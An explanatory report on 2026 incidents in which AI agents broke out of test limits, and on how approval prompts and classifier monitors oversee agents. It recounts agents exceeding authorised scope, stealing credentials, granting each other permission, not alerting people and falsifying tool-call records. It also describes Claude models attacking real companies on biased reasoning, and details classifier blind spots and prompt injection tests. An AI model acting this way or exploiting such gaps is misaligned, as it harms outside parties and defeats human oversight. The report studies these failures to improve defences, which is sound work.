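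The agents were mostly looking for information about how ExploitGym would score them. The investigators had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many already had the answer to their task but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

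The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were crossing a limit. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did, though one agent refused to take part and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines while still using stolen credentials. METR searched samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, which is enough to show that agents were commonly aware of crossing a limit but too few to give a reliable percentage.

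Agents also treated one another as a source of permission. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. No user had given either agent any authority over Hugging Face, so the second agent could not authorise the first.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person to what was happening, and none did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to report, and one remarked that there was no user to notify, but they did not look for another way. A few raised their concerns with the other agents instead.

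OpenAI set the limits of this investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the breach went, where the behaviour came from in training or how OpenAI responded. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. METR says the report notes any omission that is important to its conclusions.

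Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught these agents making mistakes, thinks they described the attackers too charitably, and cannot rule out that they were deceptive. In about 7% of the transcripts, the attacking agents had also falsified some records of their own tool calls, apparently as small tests. The participation figures are probably sound because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, but claims about the agents' motives and scruples are less certain.

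### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that in six runs, a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

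All of the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional computer and retrieve a piece of secret text. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, supplied by an outside company called Irregular, had an open connection. The models therefore did not need to break out of anything to reach the internet. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and neither knew the connection was open until the review. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

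The three models reasoned differently once there were signs that their targets were real.

In the four related runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company whose web address used the same name. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In every run it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop the attack. Twice it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

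Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early in its reasoning, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.

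The third was an internal research model. When it could not reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 others and compromised one company's application. It later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat reassured by the newest model's decision to stop. It changed its mind within six weeks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

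For part of the new assessment, researchers restarted the models at chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual tool results without the earlier context were much more likely to think the results came from a real system. The research model's decision to stop seemed partly due to luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

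Anthropic now identifies two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. A clear statement of which systems were in scope might well have stopped Opus 4.7, which assumed it had permission. It would probably have been less effective with Mythos 5, which could have treated any system it found as part of the simulation.

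In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

### Misconfiguration, or a new kind of pressure?

The systems in these events may have been so badly configured that almost any intruder would have succeeded. Capable agents may also be harder to contain in a new way, because large numbers of them can search persistently for gaps and sometimes share what they find.

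Anthropic's incidents support the first reading. The connection was open, and the company believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says "the cause was not a model deciding to break out." That is true of how the models got online, but a configuration error cannot explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. Many useful agents have internet access by design and could do the same. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions such a case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access.

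The OpenAI incident also involved ordinary failings. Agents shared a credential, a machine ran a kernel with a publicly known flaw, and staff let a run continue after an alert. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxed agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says some workloads needed packages or web pages, but it removed the package server from this environment after the breach, which suggests that Keirstead is at least partly right.

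Still, poor configuration does not explain how quickly the agents got out again. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and when it found a break-in, it closed the hole and rebuilt the server. Within two days agents had another way out. In July the agents exploited several previously unknown flaws in the package server. Skilled human attackers might have found the same flaws, but companies do not normally have tens of thousands of capable attackers inside their test environment.

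Many of these agents had a task they could not complete by legitimate means. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Two of Anthropic's first three incidents also began when a model could not reach its intended target. In a milder case, Yang and colleagues found that temporary tool errors led GPT-5.2 to try higher-privilege tools. Blocking an agent can therefore make it more likely to try to get past the remaining boundaries, at least if it has no acceptable way to give up.

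The behaviour is not limited to one company. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, though that count covers agent misbehaviour in general. The behaviour can also matter even when it is rare. It occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a test of a few hundred runs would almost certainly miss it.

The second reading seems closer to the truth for the OpenAI incident. The mistakes were real, but a shared credential or an outdated kernel can cause no harm for months if nobody is looking for it, and in this case many agents were looking. In Anthropic's incidents, the models reached real systems because of misconfiguration, but most of what they did there came from their own reasoning.

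### What the companies changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It required every workload in the affected environment to run in a small virtual machine and at first denied all outbound network access. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

In its longer-term design, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine. High-risk agents must run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. The new rules forbid both direct and indirect routes to the internet, and further controls are meant to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach. High-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service where a specific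 workflow needs it, which leaves an opening.

The company is also adding sensors and decoys to detect intrusions, using its own models to search for weaknesses, and building tools that can quickly shut down a whole class of evaluations. Responders who receive one of the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That rule would have made it much harder to let the run behind the June alert continue, but only if someone had rated the alert serious enough.

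Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has moved high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that watches for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent internal evaluations found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a breach elsewhere.

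Anthropic has also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the service that runs the model, and the access keys should be stored outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), which may be false. Evaluators should also confirm that each challenge has a solution, since an agent that cannot complete its task is more likely to look for a solution outside the test environment.

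## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

A sandbox cannot determine whether an agent should send a particular email or delete a particular file, because the user may want either action. An approval gate can pass such decisions to a person, but this protects the user only if that person reads the request, understands what it would do and refuses when something is wrong. The evidence on whether people do this is mostly from 2026 and mostly discouraging.

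### What a prompt shows and how long the answer lasts

Agents differ in what makes them stop and ask for approval. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked by default before running commands or modifying files, which Anthropic admits meant a lot of clicking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents. Codex, for example, lets its file tools change anything in the project folder without asking, but asks before they read files elsewhere. Shell commands, the typed instructions an agent uses to run other programs, usually go through a separate filter that compares their text with a list of patterns (Codex has 120 rules) and allows them, blocks them or asks the user. A prompt can also appear when a command fails inside a sandbox and the harness offers to run it again outside, so a user who approves carelessly also loses the sandbox's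 protection.

The approval prompt usually shows the command rather than its effects. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asks Codex to replace a word in a file, and the prompt shows a script of several linked commands that few people would read to the end. Short commands can show even less. Running a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

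A one-off approval covers a single action, a session-long approval covers similar actions until the session ends, and a standing approval stays in the settings until someone removes it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?* that Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI distinguish one-off approvals from broader ones. An approval's breadth matters as much as its duration. In the word-replacement example, Codex also offered to stop asking about commands that began with the same editing instruction. A user who accepted would have allowed edits to other files while thinking about only one.

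Some products give users less choice. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they could not set any permissions.

### One dangerous command among many

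People who must approve many actions pay less attention over time, which engineers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people review permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

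The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. If a refusal from either had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

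Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of the fall may reflect differences between testers, since those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly all along. Preventing fatigue would still leave most of the problem in place, because even near the start of a session about five in six testers approved a command that Anthropic considers clearly dangerous.

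One reason to be careful with these numbers is that Anthropic sells the alternative, auto mode, and published the study in the announcement that made it the default. The announcement also does not list the dangerous commands or report how often testers refused harmless ones, so it is hard to tell how well they could distinguish the two. The testers were not working on their own code, and a developer with months of work on a laptop has more to lose and so more reason to read each request. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care.

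These biases have opposite effects, and nobody has measured their size, so 13.6% is a poor estimate for any particular workplace. But developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier, and working on their own code seems unlikely to make that much difference. Willison (2026), an independent blogger responding to the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

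### How people treat prompts at work

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weak evidence that they miss dangerous actions, because most requests are probably harmless and should be approved. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, so 39% is not a detection rate. It does suggest that people will read and argue with a proposal when they can follow it and it concerns what they want done.

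Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allow anything run through a general programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost everything. These figures come from Anthropic's own records rather than from testers' behavior in an artificial study.

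Salerno and colleagues independently found similar habits. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using a fast tool. However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

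These figures are self-reported by volunteers, and people are poor judges of their own vigilance. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Although 75.3% had felt confident about perceiving AI risks, only 8.6% noticed the deception. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid too little attention to its content. The experiment did not test approval prompts, but its results suggest that the survey's 47.7% is optimistic.

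Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses without a demonstrated effect. Failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, for example in a setting known as "YOLO mode", and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information (some reports belong to both groups). One person turned off delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

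The reports cannot show how often approval prompts work, because a user who refuses a bad command has little reason to report it. They do show that too many prompts can lead users to switch them off, and then nobody reviews the rare dangerous action.

### Approving what nobody asked for

Human reviewers did better in Yan's trial of user-written rules. All participants supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Yan had 34 of them decide on each action separately, and they blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

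That is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, possibly because the set-ups differed. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18, and more than a third concerned something the user had not requested. People seem able to review actions when the requests are few, readable and fairly often wrong, but coding agents tend to produce many requests that are hard to read and nearly always fine.

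Even so, participants seemed to pay more attention to whether an action looked harmful than to whether anyone had asked for it. In this group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was not part of the task, while 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People easily approve extra actions that look helpful, and an overeager agent is most likely to propose actions of this kind.

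The 35 participants who wrote rules in advance blocked less overreach than those who decided on every action, by 20.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment. When their rules made the agent ask for approval, they approved 66.8% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. Yan cannot explain the difference, and the comparison is imperfect because the rules determined which requests people saw. Participants also approved 24 of 56 actions of a kind they had earlier said the agent should never take. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them. The study simulated a day with no real money or messages at stake, so people might be stricter in real use.

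Some overreach never triggers an approval prompt because an earlier approval already covers it. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission and found extra files and an edited introduction to the project. In both cases the agent stayed within its permissions but went beyond the task. The interviewees had assumed that their instructions would limit how the agent used its access.

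Refusals can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee, who was debugging with Codex, refused several requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he could not tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. A user who refuses a command may object to that command alone or to anything that would achieve the same result, and a "deny" button does not distinguish the two. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let people rule out a whole approach. They also warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, since repeated approvals may reflect fatigue.

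### Showing what an action would complete

Sometimes the action awaiting approval looks harmless even to an attentive reader, because the problem lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the data the user wanted to withhold.

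Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens, 20 people to each. Everyone decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
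| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last screen shows the reviewer that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen does not mark this as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the user's instruction. This information comes from software that tracks which files were made from which others, not from the agent's own account.

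Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the screen that stated the consequence than with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, each screen led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30, and one sentence may be too short to explain that many steps.

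Real reviewers would also see far fewer attacks, and someone who finds a problem in one request out of a thousand has much less reason to keep reading carefully than someone who finds one in every two. The 24.2% figure therefore probably makes the approval screen look more effective than it would be in practice.

### Approving exactly what will run

Better information helps only if it is true and still applies when the action happens. An agent influenced by an attacker may describe an email to the user's boss without mentioning that it blind-copies a stranger. The details may also change between approval and execution. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, address both problems with effect binding, which makes an approval cover exactly the effect shown to the user. European payment rules already do this by making the code that authorises a remote payment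 valid only for the amount and payee the payer saw.

Their system puts a gateway, a separate program on a machine the agent cannot control, between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call.
2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, Δ, which includes the tool, every argument and every recipient. It then computes h = H(Δ), a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any detail of Δ changes.
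3. The gateway builds the approval card from Δ. If the agent's own explanation appears, it sits in a box marked as untrusted.
4. The user approves the card on a phone, which signs h together with an identifier for this request.
5. The gateway executes the stored Δ once. If the agent returns with a different call Δ′, the fingerprints do not match and the gateway refuses.

Jing's policy gate bound its approvals in much the same way.

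Binding worked very well against changes made after approval. Scripted attempts to substitute a different action or reuse an old approval succeeded every time when an approval covered a whole session rather than a particular call, but always failed against the full system. The gateway compares fingerprints mechanically, so this result does not depend on anyone paying attention.

It is less clear whether the card helps people, because Kodathala and colleagues tested it on human approvers simulated in software, using assumed error rates. They replayed AgentDojo attacks in which the agent lied about what it was doing. A simulated approver who compared everything displayed with the task let through 54% of attacks when the agent wrote the description and 3% when the gateway wrote it. A simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible still let through 54% with the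 gateway's card, but only 5% once the researchers removed the explanation. The experiment shows what an ideal reader could do with the card, but not how closely people would read it.

The researchers also tested 15 language models as approvers, on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. The models caught 30% of attacks when given only the agent's description and 98% when given the card. In the blind-copy example, all 15 approved the action when given the description and refused it when given the card. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when given the card, and none when given the description. In most of those refusals, the models objected to placeholder text that the researchers had put in place of real messages. Excluding those cases, the refusal rate would be about 2%.

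The 30% catch rate for models helps explain the human results. Language models do not get bored or hurry to meet a deadline, yet they still missed most attacks when they saw only the agent's description, because a reviewer cannot catch what the prompt leaves out.

Many approval mechanisms still lack binding, meaning they don't tie the approval to the action that runs. Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight mechanisms from widely used agent frameworks. Three had it, one had it partly and four lacked it. The audit did not cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

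### What better prompts can repair

Better approval prompts can supply missing information and correct misleading information. Binding the approval to a specific action ensures that the approved action is the one that runs, and an approval card built from the actual tool call shows a recipient that would otherwise be hidden. A record of earlier steps lets a reviewer see where a file came from. Li and colleagues found that effective warnings interrupt people's work and are quick to check, and that just adding a security notice often made people trust the agent more.

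Designers can also ask for approval after a command runs. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts or discards them. The user can review which files changed instead of guessing what a command will do. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see the effects of their own commands noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, YoloFS held the changes for the user. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. These tests did not measure whether a tired user would read the final list of changes. YoloFS still asks before an agent reads sensitive files, because no one can undo the disclosure of a password.

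Redesigning the prompt won't make people refuse something they are happy to allow. Many of Yan's participants understood that the agent wanted to phone the airport and saw no harm in it. Prompts also don't help with actions that a standing rule already allows.

An agent can also get an unsafe action approved by asking repeatedly. Suppose a reviewer approves 24.2% of unsafe requests, the best result in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and an agent tries four different ways to do the same thing. If the decisions were independent, the chance that at least one request would be approved is 1 − 0.758⁴, or about 67%. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway limits how many requests an agent can make, but flooding the simulated approver still succeeded 45–60% of the time. They could measure flooding in seven agent frameworks, none of which limited the number of requests within a run.

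Careful review also takes time. At 33 seconds each, a hundred approvals would take 55 minutes, and Anthropic says its prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Few people would accept that for long, and the usage figures show that many don't. Detailed prompts are practical only if something else handles the routine actions and picks out the few that need a person's attention.

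## Can a second model do the approving?

Careful review of a hundred requests takes most of an hour, so Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second language model handle most of them. Anthropic's Claude Code auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 professional testers did, but the testers were easy to outperform because they approved almost everything. In other tests, auto mode's miss rate ranged from 5.7% on artificial data leaks to 81% on deliberately ambiguous requests. Much of that range arises because some tests make dangerous actions harder to distinguish from permitted ones.

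### From tool call to decision

Anthropic describes the path of a tool call as follows:

1. Fixed rules apply first. Tools that only read or search run at once, and so does anything the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because the riskiest commands would otherwise skip the check.
2. Claude can create and edit files inside the project folder without review. This saves time, and developers can inspect the edits later through version control, which records changes to files.
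3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It first gives a one-word answer without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If that answer is "block", the same model looks at the same material again, this time reasoning in writing, and makes the final decision.
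5. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

The classifier has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security or skipping a review that protects other people. It then checks what the user authorised. It treats anything Claude chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. In one case inside Anthropic, the classifier blocked Claude from putting a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

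When Claude delegates part of a task to another agent, that agent receives Claude's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so everything in it looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the instruction before the handover and the second agent's actions when the work comes back.

### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's reasoning, its messages to the user and its tool results from the classifier's input.

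Removing the agent's words prevents it from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. Removing tool results keeps out most planted instructions, since those usually arrive in a file or web page. If a web page contains instructions to send passwords to a stranger, the classifier never reads the page, but it can see that the user didn't ask Claude to send any passwords. A separate filter scans tool results and warns Claude about suspicious ones.

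When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. Kodathala and colleagues' test of model approvers also supports leaving out the agent's account.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and Claude cancels job abc123. The classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up that ID or invented it, or who owns the job. It also doesn't check the agent's reasoning for signs of trouble, so a separate monitor would have to do that.

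By August, Anthropic had restored some context by giving the classifier facts about the project, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. This seems a sensible compromise, because the facts don't depend on what the agent says about itself.

### What a 17% miss rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for 10,000 tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

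| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both looks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and one in a thousand is dangerous. That share is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. There are then 10 dangerous actions and 9,990 harmless ones:

- dangerous actions missed: 10 × 0.17 ≈ 1.7
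- harmless actions blocked: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

The classifier would block about 48 actions, roughly five out of six of them harmless. With the first look alone, it would miss only 0.7 dangerous actions but block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second look therefore lets through one more dangerous action but avoids about 800 needless refusals.

If one action in a hundred were dangerous, the number missed would rise to 17, while the number of harmless actions blocked would stay at about 40. A user would see no more false alarms than before, even though ten times as many dangerous actions were getting through.

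The 17% is also a rough figure. With only 52 cases, the usual 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that a command would delete something or overwrite a project's history, but it interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, which does not clearly authorise a forced update that overwrites earlier work. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

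Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off approvals, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends human review for important changes to live infrastructure.

### Why an independent test found 81%

If the usual mistake is to read consent too broadly, tasks with unclear consent should be especially hard. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests such tasks with 128 requests for four kinds of operations work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how clearly they named the target, how many things they could affect and how much was at stake. A fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised in each request.

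Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected a target outside the user's authority, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0%).

Ji and colleagues say this figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or that someone had later flagged, so a person had already found them objectionable. The stress test placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, often with names that differed by only a few characters, and counted any action on the wrong target as unsafe, even in a low-risk development queue.

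File edits account for another part of the gap, 51 of the 115 misses. The test environment stored its records of jobs and files inside the project folder. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for a task, it edited those records directly, and auto mode does not review edits inside the project. The set-up probably exaggerates the problem, because editing a local file does not usually delete anything from cloud storage. But some teams control live systems through files in a project folder, and for them unreviewed edits are a real risk.

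The classifier's error rates were high even when file edits are excluded. Among the actions it reviewed, it missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). It often lacked the information it needed, because facts such as whether a job belongs to the user typically appear in tool results. It blocked actions more often when the stakes were higher, but this also stopped legitimate work.

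Anthropic gives "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job" as examples of vague requests for which auto mode would block an overreaching action. In the stress test, auto mode missed 17 of 22 unsafe actions in branch clean-up and 17 of 32 in job cancellation. The requests were worded differently, so these results don't directly contradict Anthropic's examples, but they suggest that auto mode handles such cases much less reliably than the examples imply.

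The test used one agent model, ran each request once and reflects the product as it was in April. Another model judged the actions, though a person who checked 50 of them agreed with it on 44. The 81% is a poor guide to ordinary coding, where most actions are clearly within the user's authority. It better reflects what happens when someone gives an agent a loosely worded administrative job.

### When the command looks harmless

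A classifier can also interpret the request correctly and still have no way to detect the danger. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove temporary files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the standard command, but the same text deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another, because each project's build file determines what "clean" means.

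Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on two benchmarks. On 682 tasks that paired an ordinary request with a hidden hazard, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without any checks. On 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, harm occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without checks. The researchers used another company's models for both the agent and the classifier, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's product.

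The paper's alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records its effects. A separate model then reads a short report of those effects. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and restores the earlier state if it doesn't. This reduced the harm to 6.7% on the first benchmark and 7.8% on the second.

Each task in the second benchmark had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the twins without the report and 1.0% with it. Without the report, the approver compensated for missing information by refusing many commands, and no change in strictness could have enabled it to distinguish two identical commands. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

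Caper disconnects the copy from the network during a trial run because a sent email or a completed payment can't be undone. Caper covers only shell commands, and neither benchmark included an attacker who adapts to it. For local file changes, though, observing a command's effects looks much better than guessing them from its text.

### The tests behind the August launch

Anthropic published further results in August, when it made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team subscribers. The company arranged or carried out all of these tests.

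In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested it again on a set that Anthropic had never seen. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

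The held-out result is good evidence that the changes work beyond the attacks Anthropic knew about. The 7% figure is weaker evidence because it includes attacks used to improve the classifier. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates, but raises the question of what it means for a user to authorise an action in a task that runs for hours or days.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

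Users in this comparison chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do different work or use different settings. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. More importantly, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in each mode. For example, if the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode will look safer than it is.

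Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a prompt injection test, which consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with auto-review.

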